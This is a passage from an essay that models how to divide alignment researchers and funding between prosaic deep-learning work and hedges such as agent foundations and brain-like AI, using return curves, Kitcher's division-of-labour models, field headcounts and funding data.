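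Another commenter on the same post had assessed projects to help people adapt to extreme heat and found no organisations to give money to. A small alignment field can have the same problem if no one can hire or supervise a new researcher. A third reader said people should assume the logarithmic model when they know little about a problem's structure. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but it was obvious that $2 million would achieve hardly more than $1 million.

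Despite these exceptions, neglect still has one advantage. 80,000 Hours notes that a problem nobody has worked on could easily prove more solvable than people think, and that early work would reveal this. Even if the first few researchers on an architecture hedge solved nothing, they would help a funder decide whether to pay for the next twenty.

### How people apply this to alignment

Supporters of mathematical theory often make this argument. One called mathematical research programmes neglected, tractable and important, but conceded that in many possible futures they would come too late or fail, and prosaic work would succeed. Another valued prosaic research but thought the next person would add much less to it than to foundational research, because prosaic research had become much less neglected. This supporter also believed that without significant progress on foundations, humanity's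 prospects would be poor however much interpretability research people did.

The belief that alignment needs a theoretical breakthrough is a stronger argument for theory than neglectedness is. Researchers can add up the separate contributions of prosaic and theoretical work if the two are alternatives, but must multiply their chances of success if alignment requires both. Suppose prosaic researchers have a 60% chance of succeeding at their part, theorists have a 5% chance at theirs, and the two are independent. The overall chance of success is then 3%. Raising the theorists' chance by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the overall chance, twelve times the 0.05 points added by the same increase for prosaic researchers. But many prosaic researchers would deny that alignment needs a theoretical breakthrough, and for them this multiplier disappears.

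Byrnes has less need to argue from neglect, because he expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AI. On his forecast, both probability and crowding favour research on it. Someone who thinks he is probably wrong can still agree that the next researcher should work on it. If returns are logarithmic and the paradigms are equally tractable, the next researcher adds more there whenever brain-like AI's share of the probability exceeds its share of the researchers. If 5% of researchers work on it, anyone who gives it more than a 5% chance should want the next one to join them. If research on brain-like AI is ten times less tractable, the threshold rises to about 34%, and only people fairly close to Byrnes's view would agree with him.

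*Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024) uses similar reasoning to explain a 2024 donation of $25,000 to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Kidd runs MATS Research, a larger training programme for alignment researchers.

Kidd funded PIBBSS even though he thought his own programme, MATS, had the better overall mix of research, about half of it basic and half applied. PIBBSS mainly supported "blue sky" work, some of which was unlikely to succeed. But he thought it made a lot of sense given what MATS and the AI companies were already doing, because existing institutions particularly neglected such work. Mainstream funders had also moved towards applied research.

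His other reasons were that PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, and that it could develop people he called Connectors, who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought Connectors ideally needed 12 to 24 months of training, while MATS lasted ten weeks with an optional four-month extension.

Kidd applied the same marginal reasoning to his own money. PIBBSS already had a large budget, so he doubted his donation made much difference and gave only the minimum the project needed. He also worried that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability, which would bring in funding but leave "weird ideas" without an organization to support them.

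Two features of this case limit how much it can support an architecture hedge. First, Kidd admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to defer to experts. He could tell that the field was neglected more easily than whether it was tractable. Second, the worst cases he had in mind were mostly about how quickly AI would improve and how hard alignment would be, not whether developers would abandon deep learning.

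Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that June, defended its mission in the comments on Kidd's post but said she hadn't been entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because no experiment could show whether they were making progress. She wanted the programme to remain mostly theoretical, with about 10 to 15% of its fellows doing empirical machine learning, and thought it might lose something essential if that share went above 20%. Her experience suggests that the next researcher in a small theoretical field may contribute much more if someone nearby can test their ideas.

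### Whether developers would use the results in time

One reader of Kidd's post thought developers would probably ignore agent foundations even if it produced a correct theory. Alignment is much easier in a slow takeoff, where AI improves gradually enough for people to find and fix problems along the way, and the reader believed that all prominent approaches rely on this. Developers would press ahead with those approaches because they are many times easier. The reader concluded that things would probably go well without the theory if takeoff was slow, and that nobody would be using it if takeoff was fast.

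The reader saw two ways to avoid this outcome and thought both unlikely. Researchers might find strong enough evidence of a fast takeoff to make leading companies pause or change their plans, or theorists might discover a method that worked better than the usual ones even in a slow takeoff. The reader added that a low probability of success did not make the work a bad choice at the margin. In the 95 to 5 example, the next hedge researcher is worth 4.0 units, compared with 0.84 for the next prosaic researcher, so the hedge is still the better choice if developers are at least 21% as likely to use its results as prosaic results.

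Getting developers to use the research is probably less of a problem for work on brain-like AI than for agent foundations. If developers switched to brain-like AI, many of their methods for language models might stop working, and they would have a reason to look for safety research on the new systems. Agent foundations has to compete with methods that developers already use and understand.

A defender of theory described two situations in which developers might want it anyway. In the first, AI progress stalls, leaving time to design highly reliable systems. In the second, companies build AI that can do alignment research, governments agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and the AI works on the remaining problems while human theorists check its output. The sceptical reader thought the second was the best argument for agent foundations, but was unsure how well people could check ideas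 far more advanced than their own.

The reader also questioned the timing, since a moratorium would give researchers more time than they had expected. They could leave slow projects until it began and meanwhile do work that would help if the decisive period came soon. But theorists take time to train. If training a Connector takes one or two years, a three-year moratorium that began with none would be well under way before any could contribute. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people late can't fully make up for a late start.

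AI that proves difficult theorems should speed up theoretical research, but mainly where theorists already know what they want to prove. If most of the remaining work is finding the right concepts, they may still need many years.

A funder can include these doubts as multipliers. Suppose a theoretical field has five researchers, and its results would apply to any architecture. If it is as tractable as prosaic alignment, the next theorist is worth 20 units on the same scale, compared with 0.84 for the next prosaic researcher. If the theory has a 20% chance of arriving in time and developers have a 50% chance of using it if it does, the 20 units fall to 2. If there is also only a 40% chance that the theory will apply to real systems at all, they fall to 0.8, slightly below the value of the next prosaic researcher. The funder should discount prosaic work in the same way, though, because developers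 in a hurry may also skip safety methods designed for the systems they already have.

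## How returns to added researchers fall, and what follows for each rule

The hedge's nearly fivefold advantage in the 95 to 5 example depends on logarithmic returns, which Cotton-Barratt expected in fields made up of many problems of unknown difficulty. The advantage can disappear if returns fall more slowly, or become very large if they fall faster.

This section compares the possibilities using an invented community of 1,000 alignment researchers, of whom 970 do prosaic work and 30 work on architecture hedges. Developers have a 90% chance of building advanced AI with deep learning and a 10% chance of building it the way the hedges assume. The example leaves out carry-over by treating work for the wrong architecture as worthless, and the two paradigms are equally tractable unless stated otherwise.

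### The condition for the best division

Let p be the probability of the architecture that a paradigm assumes, t its tractability, n the number of researchers in it, and f the return curve, which has the same shape in every paradigm. A community of N researchers wants to make

p₁t₁f(n₁) + p₂t₂f(n₂) + …

as large as possible, subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

One more researcher in paradigm i adds pᵢtᵢf′(nᵢ) to the total, where f′ is the slope of the curve. If that figure is higher for the hedge than for prosaic alignment, moving one person from prosaic work to the hedge raises the total. Under marginal allocation, the community keeps making such moves until pᵢtᵢf′(nᵢ) is equal across all paradigms that have any researchers. A paradigm with no researchers may have a lower figure, since there is no one left to move out.

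Some large funders try to work this way. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, moves money between causes when it thinks another dollar would do more good elsewhere. In her example, a grantmaker chooses between treating malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. The grantmaker funds malaria first, and turns to cancer only once another dollar on malaria would save no more children than a dollar on cancer. The malaria programme would end up much larger, although Oehlsen notes that no philanthropic organisation is big enough to reach the point of switching to cancer. Coefficient Giving expected its 2026 grants to GiveWell's recommended charities to bring GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own minimum standard for grants.

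With logarithmic returns, f(n) = ln n and the slope is 1/n. The condition then requires pᵢtᵢ/nᵢ to be equal everywhere, so

nᵢ = N × pᵢtᵢ ÷ (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + …).

Each paradigm's share of the researchers equals its share of probability times tractability, which is proportional allocation. The two rules therefore have the same target allocation on this curve, which in the example is 900 researchers on prosaic alignment and 100 on hedges.

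At the present 970 and 30, the next prosaic researcher is worth 0.9/970, or about 0.0009, and the next hedge researcher is worth 0.1/30, or about 0.0033, which is about 3.6 times as much. That ratio falls to about 1.5 after 40 people move from prosaic to hedge research, and to 1 after 70 do. The present imbalance wastes the equivalent of only about 52 researchers out of 1,000, because the community achieves as much as one of about 948 people split 90% to 10%.

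Now suppose hedges are only a quarter as tractable. The weights become 0.9 and 0.025, and the target split is about 973 to 27, so the hedge has about three people too many. The next hedge researcher is worth about 0.9 times the next prosaic one. A fourfold difference in tractability is well within the hundredfold range from the previous section, so two people who accept the same curve and the same probabilities can still disagree about where the next researcher should go.

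### Slower and faster diminishing returns

The logarithm belongs to a family of curves whose slope is 1/n^η, where η (eta) sets how fast returns diminish. Economists call these curves isoelastic because a 1% increase in n always lowers the slope by about η%. If η is 0, every researcher adds as much as the first. If η is ½, total value grows with the square root of n. If η is 2, total value approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of the field cuts the value of the next researcher to a quarter.

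If a research manager accepts every available project above some standard, halving the standard gives her four times as many projects when η is ½, twice as many when η is 1, and about 1.4 times as many when η is 2. A field with a low η has many unstarted projects that are nearly as good as the ones already under way.

Applying the equal-slope condition to this family gives

n₁/n₂ = (p₁t₁ ÷ p₂t₂)^(1/η).

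The likelier paradigm therefore gets more than its proportional share when η is below 1, and less when η is above 1.

| η | How total value grows | Best division (prosaic / hedge) | Value of next hedge researcher ÷ next prosaic researcher, at 970 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | n to the power 0.625 | 997 / 3 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | √n | 988 / 12 | 0.63 |
| 1 | ln n | 900 / 100 | 3.6 |
| 2 | a ceiling minus 1/n | 750 / 250 | 116 |

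Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 in 2021 to model GiveWell's returns. If returns to alignment research fell as slowly as that, 30 people on hedges would be ten times too many. Adding the next researcher to a hedge is better only if η is above about 0.63. If hedges are a quarter as tractable, that threshold rises to about 1.03, so even logarithmic returns (η = 1) would not quite favour the hedge.

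A proportional allocator chooses 900 to 100 in every row. That would look like a plain mistake if we knew that η was ½ or 2, but hardly anyone can claim to know η for alignment research, and some wrong guesses waste much more effort than others. The next table compares four divisions of 1,000 people under three of the curves. Each entry is the number of researchers who would achieve as much if they were divided ideally for that curve.

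| Division | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 988 / 12 | 1,000 | 880 | 173 |
| 970 / 30 | 996 | 948 | 375 |
| 900 / 100 | 956 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 750 / 250 | 839 | 930 | 1,000 |

The proportional split is always worth at least 800 well-placed researchers. The present split is slightly better than the proportional one if returns fall slowly, and far worse if they fall fast. This seems a better defence of proportional allocation than the claim that returns are exactly logarithmic. But it depends on treating a fast fall in returns as a serious possibility, and someone confident that η is ½ or less should prefer the present split.

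Because ln 0 is minus infinity, the logarithm also makes it infinitely bad to leave any paradigm empty, however improbable its architecture. A more sensible curve is ln(1 + n/m), whose slope is 1/(m + n). Here m is the field size at which the next researcher is worth half as much as the first. With m = 50, the next hedge researcher is worth 1.4 times the next prosaic one, compared with 3.6 times under the logarithm, and the best division is 940 to 60. Once m reaches 125, the hedge should have nobody. The case for a small hedge therefore depends heavily on whether its first few dozen researchers add much more than later ones.

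### Returns that run out

A line of research may also have a limited chance of working, which extra people eventually stop improving. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied this case with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can interpret X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. All agree that the photographs give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use them, and they have not yet found the structure.

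Kitcher, a philosopher of science, asked how a planner would divide N chemists to maximise the chance that somebody finds the answer. If n of them use the photographs, that chance is

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − (the chance that both methods succeed).

He assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed, which removes the last term. He called the assumption nontrivial but said that it only simplified the algebra and that the qualitative conclusions hold without it.

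The assumption is quite natural for rival architectures. If success means solving alignment for the architecture that developers use, prosaic alignment and the hedge cannot both succeed. The assumption fits method-independent research badly, because agent foundations and prosaic alignment could both solve the problem for the same deep learning system. If prosaic researchers have a 60% chance of solving it, and agent foundations researchers' chances are independent of theirs, 60% of the agent foundations successes would be redundant because prosaic researchers would have succeeded too.

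Kitcher first supposed that the chance of success follows

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ on the right is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly it responds to them. The slope is kpᵢe^(−kn). Setting the two slopes equal gives

p₁e^(−kn) = p₂e^(−k(N−n)).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln p₁ − kn = ln p₂ − kN + kn, and therefore

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

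In the invented case, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, which assumes that unlimited effort would solve alignment for either architecture. Kitcher required their sum to be less than 1, but the formula uses only their ratio, so halving both would not change the result.

If k is 0.01, a field needs about 69 researchers to reach half of its potential, and the best division puts about 610 researchers on prosaic alignment and 390 on the other field. If k is 0.001, a field needs about 693 researchers to reach half of its potential. The formula then gives about 1,599 researchers for prosaic alignment, but only 1,000 exist, so all of them should work on it.

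The formula implies that prosaic alignment should have ln(p₁/p₂) ÷ k more people than the hedge, however large the community is. With k = 0.01 this difference is about 220, so the first 220 researchers should all do prosaic work and later arrivals should split evenly between the two fields. With k = 0.001, the hedge should get nobody until prosaic alignment has about 2,200. Proportional allocation ignores this effect, since it gives the hedge 10% of the community whether there are 50 researchers or 50,000.

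The proportional split does fairly well even here. With k = 0.01, the overall chance of success is 92.6% at the present split of 970 to 30, 96.3% at the proportional split of 900 to 100, and 99.6% at the best division. With k = 0.001, it is 56.2% at the present split, 54.4% at the proportional split, and 56.9% if everyone does prosaic work. Moving from the present split to the proportional one therefore gains almost four percentage points at the higher k and loses about two at the lower.

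The fast case is hard to believe for prosaic alignment, however, because it would mean that 970 researchers had come within 0.01% of everything the field could ever achieve, and the next one would add practically nothing. If prosaic researchers still have a great deal to do, k must be much smaller. The recommendation for the next researcher changes at a k of about 0.0023, where a field needs roughly 300 people to reach half of its potential.

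### Critical mass

Kitcher doubted that his first curve was realistic, because it is steepest at the very beginning. Progress might instead be slow until a field has enough people, then speed up, then slow down again as the field fills. Let S be the number of researchers at which extra people stop helping. His second curve is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ × (3(n/S)² − 2(n/S)³) for n below S,

and simply pᵢ above it. The next researcher adds most when the field is half full.

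If S is less than half the workforce, the community can fill both fields, and any division that does so is best. If S is at least as large as the whole workforce, everyone should join the likelier field. Between those limits, the community should leave the likelier field slightly short of full and put the last few people in the other field. With S = 600 in the invented case, the best division is about 585 people in the likelier field and 415 in the other.

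With this curve, the effect of adding one researcher can be misleading. Suppose the hedge would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if it had 200 researchers, and each researcher moved out of prosaic work lowers that chance by a fixed 0.05 points. The hedge now has 30 researchers, 15% of the number it needs, and they produce only 6% of the possible gain. A thirty-first would add about 0.04 points, less than she would add in prosaic work.

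| Hedge researchers | Value of the hedge (points) | Net value if each is worth 0.05 elsewhere | Net value if each is worth 0.06 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| 50 | 1.6 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 150 | 8.4 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Someone who places one researcher at a time would never expand this hedge. That is a mistake if each person would add 0.05 points elsewhere, because a hedge of 150 people would add more than those people would elsewhere. If each person would add 0.06 points elsewhere, no size of hedge would add as much, and the community would do better to move the 30 people already working on it.

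Whether to fund the hedge depends on its highest average value per researcher. On Kitcher's curve, the average peaks when the field is three quarters full, which here means 150 people adding about 0.056 points each. If researchers would add less than that in prosaic work, the community should grow the hedge slightly past 150, until the next person would add no more to it than to prosaic work. If they would add more than that in prosaic work, the community should not fund the hedge at all. A hedge of 30 is wrong in both cases. A funder might still keep 30 people on to preserve their expertise or to find out whether the threshold exists, but the curve doesn't account for those benefits.

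Kitcher noticed that one researcher switching to a new method may not be enough to make it worthwhile, and that it helps if several switch together. A laboratory director can do this by bringing graduate students along. An alignment funder could do the equivalent by financing a whole team for several years, or by making each grant conditional on enough other people joining.

In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) make a related objection to how charity evaluators estimate the value of another dollar. Evaluators work out what recent donations achieved and assume that the next one will achieve about the same, a method Côté and Steuwer call "myopic marginalism". This works for malaria nets, where buying one more net is much like buying the last one, but it fails where benefits come in large, discrete steps.

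In Côté and Steuwer's example, a farmer has to clear lumps of magma from her field, and each lump takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone. If the farmer inferred that the next worker would achieve nothing either, she would never hire anybody. She should instead compare what teams of different sizes could do and hire the one that offers the best value. To credit each worker, they suggest the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. This credits each of the two lifters with half a lump.

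Their objection applies to a way of estimating returns, not to the goal of doing the most good. Mnemosyne can still compare the value of a two-person team with what two people could do elsewhere, as the table does, because she knows that a lump takes two people. Similarly, the builders of a water treatment plant usually know its fixed costs. An architecture hedge may have some costs of this kind, such as the software its researchers need before they can run any experiment.

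Côté and Steuwer worry more about thresholds whose location is unknown. Their main case is harmful social customs that persist because each family follows the others, and that collapse once enough families stop. Nobody knows beforehand how many are enough, and history may offer little help. Only China practised foot-binding, for instance, so campaigners there could not have learned the number from another country. The number of researchers needed for a conceptual breakthrough in alignment may be just as hard to know in advance.

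Adding one researcher can be easier to justify when nobody knows where a threshold lies. Suppose the hedge yields all 10 of its points only when it reaches a certain number of researchers. If that number is known to be 200, the thirty-first researcher adds nothing alone. If it is equally likely to be any number from 31 to 200, she has a 1 in 170 chance of being the one who reaches it, so she adds about 0.059 points in expectation. Cotton-Barratt's model smooths out all-or-nothing problems in the same way. Côté and Steuwer would question whether anyone has good grounds for the range. They conclude that we should admit our methods distinguish between charities much less finely than we would like. For a hedge, this means that a computed advantage of 20 or 30% either way should count for very little.

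They also argue that a test that cannot detect success in one kind of project cannot fairly compare it with another kind. If a hedge is below critical mass, the thin output of its first 30 researchers is weak evidence of what 150 would produce. But supporters of any unproductive field can make the same excuse. The argument is more convincing when they can name something that 150 people could do together and 30 could not, such as maintaining a shared test environment while others check the results.

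Growth may also help the large field. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, compare groups of scientists to computer platforms. Each group shares methods and ideas about which problems matter, and newcomers have to put effort into learning them. A larger group offers more chances to cooperate and more recognition for a solution, so each new member makes it more attractive to the next. Members still compete within a group, but De Langhe and Greiff find that Kitcher's results about how scientists spread out no longer hold when several groups compete.

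Their model concerns what attracts scientists, and an attractive field need not be productive. If cooperation did make each new prosaic researcher more productive than the last, however, equalising marginal values would be wrong, because it gives the best division only where returns diminish. If value grew with n², the marginal values in the invented case would be equal at 100 prosaic researchers and 900 on hedges. That is the worst possible division, yielding a tenth of what the community would achieve by putting everybody on prosaic alignment.

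### Evidence on returns to research effort

The studies below cover whole economies, university departments, teams of coauthors and charities. None measures an alignment paradigm, so they can suggest a plausible range for η but cannot determine its value.

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

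(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ.

A is the level of technology, I is research effort and θ is a constant. An exponent λ below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = ¾ and β = 2.4 to estimate how fast technology would progress if AI greatly increased research effort. With λ = ¾, doubling the number of researchers raises the current rate of progress by 68%.

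Applying these numbers to the 970 to 30 case shows how much depends on what a funder values:

- If she cares about progress over a short period, in which ideas do not become noticeably harder to find, value grows with n^0.75 and η is 0.25. The next hedge researcher is worth about a quarter of the next prosaic one.
- Over a long period that starts from very little knowledge, solving the equation makes A roughly proportional to n^(λ/β), or n^0.31. If she values A itself, η is about 0.69, the next hedge researcher is worth 1.2 times the next prosaic one, and the best division is about 961 to 39.
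- If she thinks each doubling of A is equally valuable over that long period, returns are logarithmic, and the familiar 3.6 and 900 to 100 come back.

The long-period readings seem to fit a young hedge better. Which of them applies depends on whether safety increases in proportion to what alignment researchers know or with each doubling of that knowledge, and nobody has a measure of alignment knowledge that could settle this.

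The exponents are uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to US data from 1948 to 2014, taking A to be total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, which would mean increasing returns, but the standard error was about 0.8. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together (correlation 0.974) that the 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They also cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. On balance, the economic evidence favours diminishing returns but does not show how fast they diminish.

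An estimate of λ that is accurate for a field of one size can be wrong for a field of another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, set to match λ = ¾ at today's level. The two versions agree for small changes in effort, but if effort grows tenfold, progress speeds up 5.6-fold under the original curve and only 2.7-fold under the logarithm. Prosaic alignment is 32 times the size of the hedge in the invented case, so applying an estimate from one field to the other would mean extrapolating even further.

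Studies of smaller groups give mixed results. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (2018) compared university research groups of different sizes and found largely constant returns in 106 fields and increasing returns in 18. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) found that scientists' output rose less than proportionally with their number of coauthors, probably because large collaborations are hard to manage. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) found that marginal returns fall as funding becomes more concentrated.

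The finding of constant returns is compatible with diminishing returns for a whole field. A university can double its chemistry department without noticeably using up the world's chemistry problems, but doubling the number of people in a field leaves each with fewer good problems. The 18 fields are more informative about critical mass. They were spread across the disciplines with no pattern, which suggests that larger groups sometimes do better per person but that a funder should not assume a particular hedge will.

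Grantmakers' judgements are more directly relevant to this decision. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) compares a charity that distributes bednets with one that researches malaria treatments. Each charity's score is how many times more good a dollar does there than if it went to someone earning $50,000 a year. The bednet charity might score 1,100 for the first $10 million and 1,000 for the next $10 million. The research charity might start at 2,000 but fall to 500, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

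If the research charity starts from nothing and has isoelastic returns, those scores imply an η of about 0.68, compared with 0.07 for bednets. An η of 0.68 would make the best division about 962 to 38, and it is almost the same as the 0.69 from the growth equation. The agreement is probably luck, since Berger and Favaloro made up their scores to illustrate a point. Both values are just above 0.63, the threshold above which the next researcher is worth more on a hedge. The advantage is only about 20%, and it would disappear if hedges were even slightly less tractable.

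Open Philanthropy's default assumption of logarithmic returns would favour the hedge more clearly. Berger and Oehlsen, writing for Open Philanthropy, add that a funder's returns depend on who else is paying. GiveWell's many other donors cover its best opportunities, so an extra grant from Open Philanthropy hardly changes the value of the next one. Coefficient Giving has since repeated this as one reason it sees GiveWell's returns as flatter than its own. Prosaic alignment resembles GiveWell in this respect. With logarithmic returns, funding ten more prosaic researchers lowers the value of the next one by 1%, while funding ten more on the hedge lowers it by 25%. A funder can therefore plan a large prosaic budget from a single estimate of marginal value, but needs a new estimate after every few people she adds to the hedge.

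## How crowded each kind of research is, and whether a small field is undervalued

The value of adding a researcher to a small hedge depends heavily on how many people already work on it. If returns are logarithmic, a funder who thinks a hedge has five researchers when it has ten will overestimate the value of adding another by a factor of two. She also needs to know why the field is small, because the people who stayed away may have had good reasons.

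### How many people work on each paradigm

The most detailed count by organisation is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which found about 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety research. One FTE is one person working full time, or two working half time. The author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made an intuitive guess. Each organisation has a single category, and adding up the rows gives this split:

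| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or unclassified technical work | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of AI systems | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| Security, control and other small categories | 67 | 11% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.3% |
| Other theory and provably safe AI | 5 | 0.8% |
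| Brain-like AI | 1 | 0.2% |

Byrnes is the one person working on brain-like AI. Another 10 people worked on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2024, and the institute's technical programme is counted as closed from then on.

The categories are coarse. The count lists all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, though the company has a dozen other safety teams. The totals for companies are probably low. The author estimated them partly from published research, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. The count also leaves out anyone who works on safety only some of the time.

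Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen since an earlier version in 2022, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher. The author replied that the new version covered more organisations and assumed, for simplicity, that each had always been its present size. That assumption inflates the estimates for past years but doesn't affect the current one, so the upward revisions are weak evidence of an undercount. A better reason to expect an undercount came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, who said that dozens of organisations doing some safety work were missing.

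Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts by research agenda instead. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and usually gave a range:

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model by training on its outputs) | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 |
| Safeguards that block harmful outputs | more than 100 |
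| Control (getting safe work from models that may be hostile) | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions (a general theory of concepts) | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |

These figures can't be added up to get a total because the same person can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page. Byrnes, for example, is listed under both brain-like AI and reinforcement learning. The reviewers used only public information and say they mostly captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. They therefore probably missed more theorists than engineers.

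The two counts disagree most about whom to include. Arb Research counts more than 500 people as working on iterative alignment "in some sense", because most AI companies have teams doing this work when they turn a raw language model into a usable product. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only 15 people at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Prosaic alignment therefore has about 600 researchers or well over 1,000, depending on whether people who train chatbots to follow instructions count as alignment researchers. Under the definition used here, they count if they aim to make advanced AI pursue the intended goals, but many of them probably have several aims at once.

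Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at the company with the smallest share.

Academic papers suggest that both counts miss many prosaic researchers. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It labelled 2,328 as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The 27 agent foundations papers understate theorists' output, since theorists often publish on forums, but academics outside the known safety organisations appear to do mostly prosaic work.

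### Byrnes's 95%

Byrnes's figure of "probably >95%" estimates something slightly different, the share of people in both governance and technical research who accept the premise that language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he supports it by naming organisations where he thinks nearly everyone accepts that premise, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, before finding one that did not depend on today's language models or their continuous improvement.

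A run of 20 is less informative than it sounds. If 95% of posts shared the premise, a run at least that long would occur about 36% of the time, and at 86% it would occur about 5% of the time. Counting posts also counts frequent writers more than once. But the forum is one of the main places where theorists publish, so its posts would tend to understate how common the premise is. The headcounts also fit his estimate, since agent foundations, other theory and brain-like AI together make up about 2% of the 604 FTEs, although some of the 190 people doing mixed work may belong with them.

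Byrnes adds that many of these people, if asked directly, would say that important changes in AI algorithms are possible before superintelligence, but that they answer every other question as if they expected none. So his 95% describes how people work, and doesn't mean that 95% of experts reject other architectures.

### How much the uncertainty matters

The counts make the earlier calculations more realistic. Suppose again that deep learning has a 90% chance and the hedge's architecture has 10%, with equal tractability and no carry-over. The table shows how many times more valuable the next hedge researcher is than the next prosaic one. It uses logarithmic returns and the gentler curve from the previous section, where the next researcher in a field of 50 is worth half as much as the first.

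| Researchers (prosaic / hedge) | Logarithmic returns | Gentler curve |
|---|---|---|
| 590 / 1 | 66 | 1.4 |
| 590 / 5 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1,180 / 1 | 131 | 2.7 |
| 1,180 / 5 | 26 | 2.5 |

Under logarithmic returns, the value of adding a researcher to brain-like AI depends heavily on whether the field already has one researcher or five. But the logarithmic model is least reliable for tiny fields, and a sensible funder would not believe that the second person is worth half as much as the first. On the gentler curve, the number of brain-like AI researchers hardly matters, while doubling the number of prosaic researchers almost doubles the advantage of funding brain-like AI as a hedge. It is therefore more useful to find out how many people at AI companies and universities do work that alignment researchers would otherwise have to do than to count brain-like AI researchers more precisely.

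### Money

Funding is growing much faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding combined. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to its count of technical researchers.

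Other funders are expanding too. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the philanthropic adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Doubling that increase gives about $354 million for 2026, assuming the second half of the year matches the first.

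Governments also fund alignment research. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that offers researchers up to £1 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced £27 million for the fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each.

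These totals do not show how much goes to each paradigm. The Alignment Project's rules would allow it to hedge by funding work on other architectures. Its *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them, and neither question mentions neural networks. But a fund open to every architecture will still support mostly prosaic work if that is what most of its good applicants do.

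Arb Research lists the funders of sparse coding, a method that breaks a network's activity into separate features, as "everyone, roughly". For brain-like AI safety it names one funder, the Astera Institute. This makes the hedge vulnerable to one organisation's change of mind, but it doesn't prove that money is the main shortage. Leaders of AI safety organisations who met in early 2026 broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than funding. If they are right, the number of researchers is a better measure of crowding than the amount of funding.

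### What a small headcount says about merit

A simple model shows when a low headcount is a reason to join a field. Suppose the impact of a field is

(k + u) × ln(r),

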